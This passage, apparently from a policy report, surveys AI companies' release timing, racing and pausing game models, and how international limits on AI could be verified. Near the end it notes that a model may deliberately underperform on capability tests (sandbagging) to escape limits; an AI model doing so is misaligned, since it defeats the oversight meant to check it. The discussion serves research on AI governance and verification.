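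Customers are still adopting a frontier model during its first four weeks. Over the next twelve weeks, the typical model loses half its share of the marketplace's revenue, and within a year it loses about 96 percent. The model stays the same and its price rarely changes, so customers are mostly leaving for better models.

Zhang and colleagues use old models as a baseline to find out who takes the lost share. They assume that models at least six months old keep the same appeal if their prices do not change. When the combined share of these models shrinks, the researchers infer that the alternatives have improved, and they attribute the loss to whichever products gained. They estimate that rivals' newer models take about four fifths of the share a frontier model loses in a year. The company's own newer models take between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers stay with the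 same company.

The rivals' share falls to 53 percent if the estimate includes only models at least a year old, but too few models are that old for this figure to be reliable.

A model can also lose market share without losing much revenue. A model with 10 percent of a market worth $1 million a week earns $100,000 a week. If its share drops to 0.8 percent while the market grows to $12 million, it still earns $96,000. OpenRouter grew about that fast, and the typical frontier model still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less than at the start. Zhang and colleagues estimate that its revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent if the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue.

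OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, by changing one piece of text in their software, while a large business with a negotiated contract may have to test and adapt its systems first. The data leave out such contracts, as well as AI companies' own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. Even on OpenRouter, how quickly a frontier model loses share depends on the task. Its share of programming work halves in nine weeks, its share of role-play takes seven months to halve, and its share of translation does not fall at all.

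These figures still imply heavy pressure to keep releasing. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, a leading company that stopped releasing models while its rivals kept up their pace would at first lose about 4 percent of its share each week. If every company selling closed models stopped, and models that anyone can download kept improving at the usual rate, each company would still lose about 1 percent of its share a week to the downloadable models.

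But pressure to release frequently is different from pressure to release just after a rival. An older model's share falls by about 23 percent in the four weeks after a rival releases a comparable model. It falls by 21 percent in the rare months without such a release, although most of those months involve models far from the frontier. The data therefore show a steady loss of customers, but they cannot show how much a company would lose by launching a few weeks later.

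### What models of release timing predict

Zhang and colleagues also built a game with two companies. Each month, each company can either pay a fixed cost to release a model at the research frontier or keep selling its current model as it ages. The frontier advances at a steady pace whatever they do, so the companies control only when they release.

In the game, a company does better by taking turns in the lead with a rival than by staying level with it. In the researchers' demand model, a company level with its main rivals has 27 percent of the market. A modest lead raises that to 46 percent, and falling behind by the same amount lowers it to 14 percent. A company that spends half its time ahead and half behind therefore averages 30 percent.

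The table shows the result for different release costs, measured as a percentage of the market's annual revenue.

| Cost of a release | Releases per company per year | Months from a rival's release to a company's own | Changes of leader per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| 0.6–0.8% | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 1–3% | No stable pattern | – | – |
| 4% | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 5 | 2.4 |

When the game has a stable pattern, the companies never release in the same month. At the lowest costs, each company releases four to six times a year, which Zhang and colleagues say matches the pace of the leading developers in their data.

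*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) predicts that releases will cluster. In the model, a product improves the longer a company works on it, but the first company to release gets most of the market. Suppose the first gets 70 percent and time is measured in years. A company without a rival would release after 2.4 years, at 91 percent of the best possible quality. With a rival, the first release would come after 0.38 years, at 32 percent.

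Qi concludes that both companies release at that early date. But by Qi's own formulas, a company whose rival released then would get a higher payoff by waiting until 2.4 years (0.21 instead of 0.15). The model therefore predicts one early release and one late one, much like Fudenberg and Tirole's contest to adopt a new technology.

Qi's model also suggests that a compulsory waiting period could backfire. If companies have to stop improving an AI model when the wait begins, they will stop earlier so they can still release it on the same date. In the example, a wait of about ten weeks (0.19 years) would reduce quality from 32 to 17 percent. A minimum safety standard would avoid this problem, because no company could meet it by stopping early.

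In Zhang and colleagues' game, companies release less often than would be best for them and their customers together. But in Qi's model they release too early, because Qi counts the harm that an unready AI system does to the public, which Zhang and colleagues leave out.

A company's releases can also bunch together when it has no rivals. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a single company that can make small, cheap updates or large, expensive ones. Because each update has a fixed cost, the company waits until its position has changed enough to justify one. It therefore goes through long quiet periods, bursts of minor updates and occasional major releases. This could explain why one company's launches bunch together, but not why several companies launch at the same time.

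### Could the timing be chance?

Anthropic earned more than any other developer on OpenRouter in 106 of the 116 weeks for which Zhang and colleagues have complete records. It released eight frontier models in that time, a median of one week after a rival's frontier release. When rivals release often, any launch is likely to come soon after one of theirs, so the short gap doesn't by itself show that Anthropic was responding to them.

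Suppose rivals release frontier models at random, once every 17 days on average. The chance of at least one release in the seven days before a given date is 1 − e^(−7/17), or 34 percent, and the median gap is 12 days. A median gap of one week would then not be surprising.

In the study's data, however, rivals released only 22 frontier models in 116 weeks, or one every 37 days. That lowers the chance that a random date falls within a week after a rival's release to 17 percent, and raises the expected median gap to 26 days. For eight releases to have a median gap of one week, at least four must have followed a rival's release by a week or less. If the companies' release dates were unrelated, that would happen about 3.5 percent of the time.

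But the study uses weekly data, so a gap of "one week" could be almost 14 days. Allowing for this makes the result much less surprising, as the table shows.

| Rivals' releases | Chance that one release closely follows a rival's | Chance that at least four of eight do |
|---|---|---|
| Every 17 days, gap of up to 7 days | 34% | 27% |
| Every 37 days, gap of up to 7 days | 17% | 3.5% |
| Every 37 days, gap of up to 14 days | 32% | 22% |

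Releases also bunch together. Models in the top quarter for capability appear at a rate of 0.54 a week. If their dates were independent, 42 percent of weeks would have at least one, but only 24 percent do. Some of this bunching may come from companies that launch several models together. If rivals' releases bunch like this and Anthropic ignored them, a close match would be even less likely than the table suggests. But if some of Anthropic's eight releases came out together, they provide fewer than eight separate tests.

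There is weak evidence, then, that the dates are related. Even a firm relationship would not show that Anthropic was responding to its rivals. The companies could all be reacting to the same new chips or research, a problem that also affects studies of drug companies. A rival might also have hurried to launch before Anthropic. If Anthropic was responding, its releases should follow rivals' releases more closely than they precede them, but Zhang and colleagues report only how closely they follow.

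When two companies release frontier models a week apart, the second company can't have built its model in response to the first, because development takes months. At most, it could have brought forward the launch of a model that was almost ready.

### Decisions that a rival changed

Accounts from inside the companies are better evidence of cause, and the clearest concerns ChatGPT. In late 2022, OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, still unreleased, and in response chief executive Sam Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. Four people familiar with the matter gave this account to Reuters, whose report appears in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026).

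ChatGPT's success then alarmed Google, which declared an internal "code red", according to Fortune (2025). Google had introduced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had kept it from the general public. In February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, it announced Bard, a chatbot that used a version of LaMDA. ChatGPT's success clearly changed Google's priorities. But Google already had the underlying model, so the episode is better evidence that rivalry made it more willing to release than that rivalry sped up its research.

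In late 2025 OpenAI was the company under pressure. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, and on 1 December Altman declared his own code red. In a memo, he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later.

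Accounts differ on whether Google's success changed that release date. 9to5Mac, citing The Verge, reported beforehand that OpenAI would bring its next upgrade forward because of the code red. GPT-5.1 had come three months after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 followed in under a month. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said OpenAI had been working on the model "for many months", according to Fortune (2025).

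OpenAI had an interest in appearing unhurried, so Simo's denial does not settle the question. The memo is stronger evidence, but it concerns the use of staff and computing power, not a release date. It also shows that a company can respond to a rival by speeding up one product and slowing down others.

### Launches that may only have coincided

Qi's most striking example of clustering is November 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 all came out. Qi says the four releases came within six days, but GPT-5.1 appeared on 12 November and Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. The dates alone cannot show which company, if any, changed its plans.

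On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released two cheaper versions of its GPT-6 model within hours. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, called the timing a sign of the companies' rivalry. Both companies had called for a slowdown at the frontier earlier that month, but neither launch was a major step up in capability. The companies competed on cost. Anthropic said its model cost about 40 percent less to run than its predecessor, and OpenAI halved an already discounted price.

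OpenAI and Anthropic again launched products on the same day, 7 October, according to *一个抢入口一个拼低价，两大模型厂商同日上新* (吕, 2026), a report in the Chinese news outlet Yicai. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT that can build charts, forms and buttons for the user's task. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for high-volume work, and cut the price of short requests by 90 percent. The two products had little in common, which makes it less likely that one launch was a direct response to the other.

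Companies that make frequent announcements will sometimes share a date by chance. If two companies each make 20 announcements a year on random working days, they can expect to coincide once or twice a year. Two coincidences in just over two weeks are less likely, but people tend to notice such pairs only after they happen. A company with a finished product could also deliberately choose its rival's date to compete for attention. To show that this happened, a reporter would need to find out when each company set its date and what it knew about the other's plans.

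### Do companies cut safety testing to keep up?

A company can release sooner by testing less, and according to several reports, some have. Qi cites industry sources who said that companies released models "without a lot of holding time" and overruled employees who asked for delays. This account is second-hand and includes no names or test durations.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days to test its models, down from months. People familiar with the process told the newspaper that competitive pressure was the reason. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. A shorter test is not necessarily worse, so the change in time alone does not show that OpenAI accepted more risk.

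Faster testing could also lead to more frequent releases, even if no company had cut testing to catch a rival. Zhang and colleagues include evaluation and safety work in the fixed cost of a release. In their game, reducing this cost from 4 to 0.4 percent of annual market revenue raises each company's releases from 1.5 to 6 a year.

A close race does not always mean less testing, at least by the companies' own accounts. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 within hours of its rival's model, but Nolan reports that the company described its alignment testing, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, as its most rigorous yet. Outside groups also evaluated the model.

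A public archive recorded the dates and quality of biologists' work, so Hill and Stein could study whether the biologists rushed. To do the same for AI, researchers would need to know how long each company tested each model, what the tests covered and what problems emerged after release. They could then check whether testing became shorter or worse when a rival's launch was near.

### Companies that waited

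Anthropic was holding back the chatbot that led OpenAI to hurry in 2022. It said in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once publicly available models had nearly caught up. Anthropic's restraint did not stop a race in chatbots, partly because OpenAI apparently responded to the project's existence rather than to a launch.

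OpenAI also delayed a stronger model while it rushed out ChatGPT. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT with an older model, and spent months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

Because Claude Mythos Preview could find serious software flaws, Anthropic gave it to organisations that defend software but not to the public. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game to compare such a limited release with a public one. In the game, attackers and defenders get a publicly released model at the same time, while a limited release gives it to defenders first and leaves attackers one generation behind. The limited release was the better choice in 95 percent of simulations for Mythos Preview, with a typical head start of 12 rounds, and in at least 80 percent for earlier models.

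This advantage depends on attackers being unable to get a similar model elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that a rival's release can end the head start. When the Chinese company DeepSeek let anyone download its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it shortened how long American companies could keep similar abilities from others by withholding their own models. The benefit of waiting therefore depends on how far behind rivals are, which a company may only be able to guess.

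AI companies sometimes hold back a model despite commercial pressure. OpenAI shelved one in September 2026 after it fell short in safety tests, although its rivals were still releasing theirs. Such decisions are easy to undercount because a company can delay a model without outsiders noticing.

### A finished model is not a released one

A release may not have a single date. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes between when a company announces a model, when it opens online access, when it publishes files that others can download, and when a particular group can use the model. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and offered online access immediately, but published the files eleven days later. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run the model, so many people who can download it cannot use it.

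A company may already be using a finished model internally before any of these dates. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes models that the public cannot use from models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or safety testing. A model can belong to both groups, and one already on sale can belong to the second. Outsiders find it especially hard to judge what the most advanced unreleased models can do.

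This gap may widen. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, and only four expected a public release. Keeping a model internal could speed up a company's own research and stop rivals from training their models on its output. One participant expected companies to sell smaller, cheaper models based on the one they kept. The need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a habit of boasting work against keeping a model internal.

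Release dates are therefore a poor measure of how fast companies are doing research. A company that launches a week after its rival may have had its model ready for months. If it then has nothing left to release, its next launch may come later even though its research hasn't slowed. Research can also speed up while the public sees no new products.

Technical leads also last longer than a model's popularity. Zhang and colleagues studied 47 cases in which a release moved a developer forward relative to the five leading developers. The average advantage fell from 0.51 standard deviations of capability to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. By comparison, a typical frontier model loses half its market share in twelve weeks. But this measure of capability, too, includes only released models, so it would miss a rival that had already caught up in private.

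## Would rivals stop if each could see the other stop?

In Fudenberg and Koh's two models, being able to watch each other's development directly, instead of guessing from releases, often helps rivals stop, but they can still race to disaster. Whether they stop depends on how large the danger is compared with the profit from further progress, how fast news travels, and what each firm expects the other to do.

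### Why the race can end when firms see each other

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that improve a technology at the same fixed speed and each decide when to stop. Stopping is permanent, on the assumption that rebuilding the teams and infrastructure would cost too much. Progress helps a firm and hurts its rival, but it also creates a hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. The hazard depends only on the frontier, the level the more advanced firm has reached, and rises as the frontier advances. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If both stop before a disaster, the hazard disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

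A firm deciding whether to continue compares the rate at which progress increases its future profits with the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it loses them all. Continuing is profitable as long as the growth rate is higher.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, progress raises the value of a firm's market by 30 percent a year. A firm that advances while an equally advanced rival stands still also takes customers from that rival, which adds another 50 percentage points to the growth rate. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and reaches 0.8 after about three and a half years.

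Neither firm will go beyond that point. Suppose firm B has already stopped there. Firm A could increase its profits by at most 80 percent a year, and the hazard has risen to match that gain, so A stops too. Now suppose both are still active. If A stops, B will see this and immediately stop for the same reason, and A's profits will be safe. If A continues, its best case is that B stands still, and even then A would do worse than by stopping. So both stop. The same reasoning works with more than two firms, as long as each can rely on the others to see it stop and respond.

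The race ends, but later than the firms would like. If both advance together, neither takes customers from the other, so two firms that could sign a binding contract would count only the 30 percent and stop after one year. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to this example.

| Situation | Years until the firms stop | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| One firm with no rival, or two bound by contract to stop together | 1.0 | 22% |
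| One firm whose rival never left the starting line | 1.9 | 44% |
| Two level firms that see each other | 3.5 | 78% |

Fudenberg and Koh use the second row as their monopoly benchmark and prove that in every equilibrium the frontier stops between that benchmark and the ceiling in the third row. In at least one equilibrium of this example, both firms go all the way to the ceiling, so even with perfect observation they stop only after a disaster has become much more likely than not.

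The ceiling also depends on the hazard continuing to rise. If the hazard levelled off below 0.8, there would be no ceiling, and the race in the model might never end.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random detection lag. In their example, the race is already very dangerous, with a constant hazard of 1 a year, so a disaster comes after a year on average. Profits grow at 50 percent a year with a firm's own progress and shrink at 25 percent a year with its rival's, and the discount rate is 10 percent. The table gives payoffs, measured in years of current profit, for an average lag of one year.

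| Outcome for a firm | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| The rival has stopped, and the firm races until it finds out | 6.9 |
| The firm stops, and the rival races until it finds out | 4.7 |
| Both firms race forever | 1.2 |
| The firm stops, and the rival races forever | 0.7 |

A firm that stops first loses customers and still faces the danger until its rival finds out. If that took more than 15 years on average, stopping first would be worth less than racing. Racing forever would then be an equilibrium, and it would make disaster certain, although the firms could still avoid disaster by stopping together.

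The 15-year limit in this example is long because the firms expect a disaster within a year and so have little to gain from racing. By the same formula, the limit falls to about five years if the hazard is just above 0.5.

With shorter lags, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would prefer to stop second. In the table, stopping second is worth 6.9 and stopping first 4.7, so each firm has a reason to hold out, which economists call a war of attrition. Firms gain less by holding out when the lag is shorter. With an average lag of one month, stopping second is worth 9.6 and stopping first 9.1. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast enough, the expected delay beyond the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

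### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then allow that a rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever it sees. A firm's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being rational. Doubt about this is realistic, since people in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment often took risks against their own interest.

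Trust falls into three zones. The boundaries below are for the same example with an average lag of two years.

| Trust in the rival | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until a disaster happens |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop together, or both may race forever |
| Above 17% | Endless racing by two rational firms is no longer certain in any equilibrium, and becomes less likely as trust rises |

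In the lowest zone, a firm that stops is too likely to be left behind by a rival that never stops. In the middle zone, a firm will stop on a date when it expects a rational rival to stop too, but it will not stop first. In the highest zone, a firm would rather stop first than race forever if it expects its rival to keep racing until the rival sees it stop. At 50 percent trust, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most 4 percent.

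These boundaries are low because the danger is extreme. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, firms would race forever at any trust below 38 percent, and there would be no middle zone. Firms need more trust to stop when the technology is less dangerous, because each has more to lose by stopping alone and less to gain if its rival follows.

### Why faster detection can hurt

Suppose the hazard is 1 again, trust is about 8 percent, and rational firms are expected to stop today. A firm can stop as expected, or it can keep racing until it has proof that its rival stopped. If the firms have no common date for stopping, a firm can stop first and hope that its rival follows. Racing forever is worth 1.18 if the rival never stops either.

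| Average lag | Stop together on the date | Wait for proof | Stop first, with no common date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| 1 month | 1.51 | 1.87 | 1.43 |

With a four-year lag before a firm can see whether its rival has stopped, waiting for proof is too dangerous, so a rational firm stops on the common date. With a one-year lag, proof would come soon enough that each firm does better to wait for it. But if both wait, neither stops, so the proof never comes. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so the only equilibrium is endless racing. With a one-month lag, the common date still doesn't help, but a rival would respond to a stop so quickly that stopping first is better than racing.

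At this level of trust, cutting the average detection lag from four years to one therefore removes the firms' only way to stop. Faster detection helps again only once the lag falls below about seven months.

Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that this problem arises only in a narrow range of trust, between about 7 and 12 percent in this example. If the hazard were 0.6, the range would be about 34 to 42 percent, a level of trust that is easier to imagine among real competitors. Above that range, faster detection makes endless racing harder to sustain, and it does not rule out a joint stop first.

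The result also depends on how a firm gets proof that its rival has stopped. A firm gains by waiting for proof because it can keep racing in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no inspectors who could halt both firms at the same moment. If it did, neither firm could race while waiting for news of the other.

### Firms that can slow down and start again

A firm that pauses can usually resume later. Fudenberg and Koh note that this undermines the argument for a ceiling in *Racing to Ruin*, which assumes that a firm that stops must stay stopped. But being able to resume also lets a firm slow down and threaten to race again if its rival doesn't slow down too.

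Fudenberg and Koh study this possibility in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, which a pause removes only once the threshold has caught up. Firms "pace" when they move at speed *g*, as fast as the threshold.

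Suppose *g* is 0.5 and the discount rate, *r*, is 0.10. A year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit at a rate α of 0.30 and lowers its rival's at a rate β of 0.25, so if both race, their profits grow by 5 percent a year. Two level firms that start at the safety threshold can pace forever, which is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)), or 13.3 years of current profit, to each. If both race and the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, each gets 1/(*r* − α + β + λ).

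| Hazard above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 14.3 | 13.3 | Racing only |
| 3% a year | 12.5 | 13.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 5% a year | 10.0 | 13.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 10% a year | 6.7 | 13.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% a year | 4.0 | 13.3 | Pacing only |

The lower boundary is (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 2.5 percent a year, which is how much faster the firms' profits grow when both race than when both pace. If the hazard is below that, both prefer racing, so no agreement to pace can hold without outside enforcement.

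The upper boundary is (1 − *g*)α, or 15 percent a year, which is how much faster a firm's profits grow if it races instead of pacing while its rival's behaviour stays the same. Above it, a firm that is ahead would slow down for its own sake, even against a rival that always races, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the boundaries, both firms prefer mutual pacing and can see everything the other does, yet they may still race. Suppose the hazard is 5 percent and firm A slows down. Firm B can now advance the frontier alone. Racing adds 15 percentage points a year to B's profit growth, which is more than the hazard, so B races unless it expects A to punish it. If B races, A has lost customers by slowing down and still faces the full danger, so A does better to race too.

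Fudenberg and Koh test such a slowdown with different numbers. A firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up and then races again, while the rival races throughout. The slowdown is worth 0.3396 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start.

The pacing equilibrium works because each firm expects the other to keep pacing unless one of them breaks away, in which case both race. This threat is believable because racing is also an equilibrium. B would race at any hazard below 15 percent without the threat, but with it, pacing can hold at hazards as low as 2.5 percent.

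### What makes pacing easier

Faster progress on safety lowers both boundaries, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries would fall to 1 and 6 percent. More patient firms also find pacing easier if the hazard rises as they get further ahead of safety, because they care more about the greater dangers that come later. If the hazard is constant, patience does not affect the boundaries.

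Fiercer rivalry can also make pacing possible. If a rival's progress hurts a firm almost as much as its own progress helps it, two racing firms gain little overall. If rivalry were weaker, with β at 0.22 instead of 0.25, the lowest hazard at which pacing is possible would rise from 2.5 to 4 percent, which would rule out pacing at a hazard of 3 percent.

Starting early also matters, because two evenly matched firms that are already above the safety threshold have to pause, without growing, while the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that the firms would be willing to pause for up to 4.6 years at a hazard of 5 percent, but only up to 1.2 years at 3 percent. If safety needs longer to catch up, both firms prefer to keep racing.

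In the middle region of this example, there is an equilibrium where the firms take turns racing and waiting, and both earn more than they would by pacing. But this takes the frontier past the safety threshold, so two firms negotiating by themselves might choose an agreement that is more dangerous than pacing.

### How long a lag pacing can survive

In the final part of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's new models stay hidden for a fixed time, *L*, until it releases them. A firm that breaks away can race for *L* years before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but the cheat keeps a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Its payoff from cheating, counted from the release of its first secretly developed model, is

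B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)s) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β + λ)s) ds

The first integral covers the years before the rival responds, and the second the years after. Between the two boundaries, pacing is an equilibrium only if B(*L*) is no more than the 13.33 from honest pacing.

With a hazard of 5 percent, B(*L*) simplifies to 50e^(0.025*L*) − 40. Cheating is worth 11.3 with a lag of one year, so pacing holds, but 13.9 with a lag of three years, so pacing fails. Cheating and pacing are worth the same at a lag of about 2.6 years.

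| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | None, because pacing always fails |
| 3% a year | 0.53 years |
| 5% a year | 2.6 years |
| 10% a year | 8.9 years |
| 15% a year or more | No limit |

Fast detection therefore matters most when the danger is only moderately greater than the profit from racing. A firm facing a large hazard has little reason to cheat, while one facing a 3 percent hazard would cheat if it could hide its progress for more than about six months.

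Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, inside companies to report on unreleased models. This would shorten the lag before each firm sees its rival's progress. But with any lag at all, mutual racing remains an equilibrium however high the hazard is, because a firm that is level with its rival and slows down alone cannot reduce the danger the rival creates.

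The limits depend heavily on invented numbers. Setting β to 0.22, for example, lowers the limit at a 5 percent hazard from 2.6 years to about 1.5. The model also assumes that hidden systems earn nothing and endanger nobody before release. But a company can benefit from an unreleased model immediately by using it for research, which would make a secret lead more valuable than the formula implies. An accident could also happen during training, which would make a secret lead more dangerous.

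### Unequal firms

The firms in both models have the same profits and the same top speed, but one may start ahead. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader has to give up its lead by pacing at the safety threshold while the follower races to catch up. In the example with a 5 percent hazard, a leader is willing to do this if its lead is no more than about 15 months of full-speed work, but keeps racing if it is further ahead. With a 3 percent hazard, the limit is about three months.

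An agreement that preserved the lead would suit the leader better, but the follower might refuse it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leader and a follower deciding whether to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Suppose each values winning at 1 and losing at 0, racing alone doubles a racer's odds of winning, and a winner that has raced causes a catastrophe 10 percent of the time. By the paper's formula, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning prefers to keep to a mutual moratorium if it values a catastrophe at 0 or less. A follower with a 20 percent chance prefers to keep to it only if it values a catastrophe at −3 or less.

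The two models differ on who is harder to persuade because the lead disappears in only one of them. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower draws level, so the leader bears most of the loss. In the moratorium model, the leader keeps its better chance of winning, so the follower has more reason to break away.

### Many firms

If firms observe each other instantly and have no doubt about anyone's rationality, the argument for a ceiling holds for any number of firms. Doubts make it fragile, because one firm can advance the frontier alone, so a stop removes the danger only if every firm stops. If a firm is 90 percent sure of each rival and treats them as independent, it is 90 percent sure of success with one rival but only 39 percent sure with nine. News of a stop also has to reach every firm. If each of nine rivals learns of it after a separate random lag of the kind in *Racing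 to Ruin*, the last one takes almost three times as long as the average.

In Polborn's model, by contrast, adding players weakens the temptation to take risks, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. If winning is as good as a disaster is bad, the temptation is about half as strong with ten players as with two. But the model assumes that players know one another's preferences. In a real race, each added firm raises the chance that one is unusually reckless, and the most reckless player sets the limit for all. Even in Polborn's model, a complete lack of restraint is always an equilibrium, because a player that holds back alone loses ground without making anyone safer.

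### When rivals disagree about the danger

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard and agree on it. But firm A might believe it is 5 percent a year while firm B believes it is 2 percent. By B's estimate, mutual racing is worth 14.3 and pacing 13.3. The firm with the lower estimate therefore decides the outcome, because B will race even if it can see that A is pacing.

More inspection of A would not change B's mind. To A, B would look like the rival in *Racing to Ruin* that never stops, even though B is acting rationally on its own estimate of the danger. A's trust in B therefore has to account for how likely B is to take the danger seriously. In this case, convincing evidence of the danger could do more than faster detection.

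Such evidence may be hard to find before a disaster. Polborn describes how the Manhattan Project's scientists disagreed about the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Hans Bethe was convinced there was none, while Enrico Fermi joked on the way to the first test that the chance was about 10 percent. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had said he would stop if the chance was above roughly three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. An early hydrogen bomb later exploded with two and a half times its predicted force because its designers had misjudged one ingredient of the fuel.

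Firms could also disagree about where the safety threshold is. If B believed safety research was further along than A did, B might think it was pacing while A thought B was racing. A would then start racing in response, although neither had meant to cheat.

Stopping may not end the danger, however. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that the hazard stays at its highest level after both firms stop. Since firms cannot escape the hazard they already face, they care about how much further progress would add to it. This assumption removes the ceiling of three and a half years in the earlier example. A higher but constant hazard can also prolong the race, because firms that expect a disaster anyway have less to protect.

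### Harm to others and outside enforcement

The firms in both models restrain themselves only to protect their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted the losses to society. If a disaster harmed the public but did not reduce the firms' profits, they would treat the hazard as zero and race. Even when a disaster would destroy both firms, they ignore the harm to everyone else, so they may accept far more danger than the public would.

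Neither model includes a court or regulator, so a firm's only punishment for cheating is that its rival races too. A fairly small outside penalty could sometimes be enough to deter cheating. With a 3 percent hazard and a one-year lag, cheating is worth 14.1 and pacing 13.3, so an expected penalty worth about nine months of current profit would remove the advantage of cheating. A penalty could also keep firms pacing when the hazard is too low for them to choose to pace on their own, but it would then have to outweigh the gain that both firms make from racing.

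A firm might also commit itself to pacing. Such a commitment slows rivals in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* an unconditional promise to pace works only if the hazard is above the upper boundary. Below it, a rival that knew the firm would pace regardless would race ahead. The firm would do better to promise to pace only as long as its rival does, and to make sure it can find out in time if its rival stops.

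## What would have to be checked, and would a violation be found in time?

How quickly AI competitors could discover a violation depends on what they agree to limit. Inspectors could start counting chips and visiting data centres now, but they cannot yet reliably tell what the chips are computing, and a better algorithm may involve nothing physical for them to count. They might also discover a secret project too late for anyone to respond.

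### What a limit could apply to

AI improves through more computing power, better data and better algorithms. Most proposals would limit computing power, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. The computing power needed for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

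Two proposals from 2023 shaped later research. Yonadav Shavit suggested in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep enough records to prove how they had produced each snapshot, and inspectors would track new chips so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. Mauricio Baker drew lessons from how nuclear treaties are verified. Gan credits Baker with stressing quick detection and rules that change with the technology.

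The table compares five things that an agreement could limit.

| Limit on | What inspectors would check | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many AI chips each side has, and where they are | What the chips are doing |
| Training runs | How much computation went into each new model | Better algorithms, which achieve more with less computation |
| Automated research | Whether AI systems are doing AI research | Research that looks like ordinary use of an AI system |
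| Capability | How well each model does on tests | Models that developers hide, or that deliberately do badly |
| Release | Which models customers can use | Everything that a company keeps for itself |

A limit on capability addresses the danger most directly, but a dangerous model already exists by the time anyone can test it. The test may also be misleading, because a model may deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), lists sandbagging among the open problems.

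Automated research is hard to limit because a chip runs the same model whether the model is answering a customer or designing an experiment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that checking every use of a model is difficult and might require new chips or tamper-proof enclosures around existing ones.

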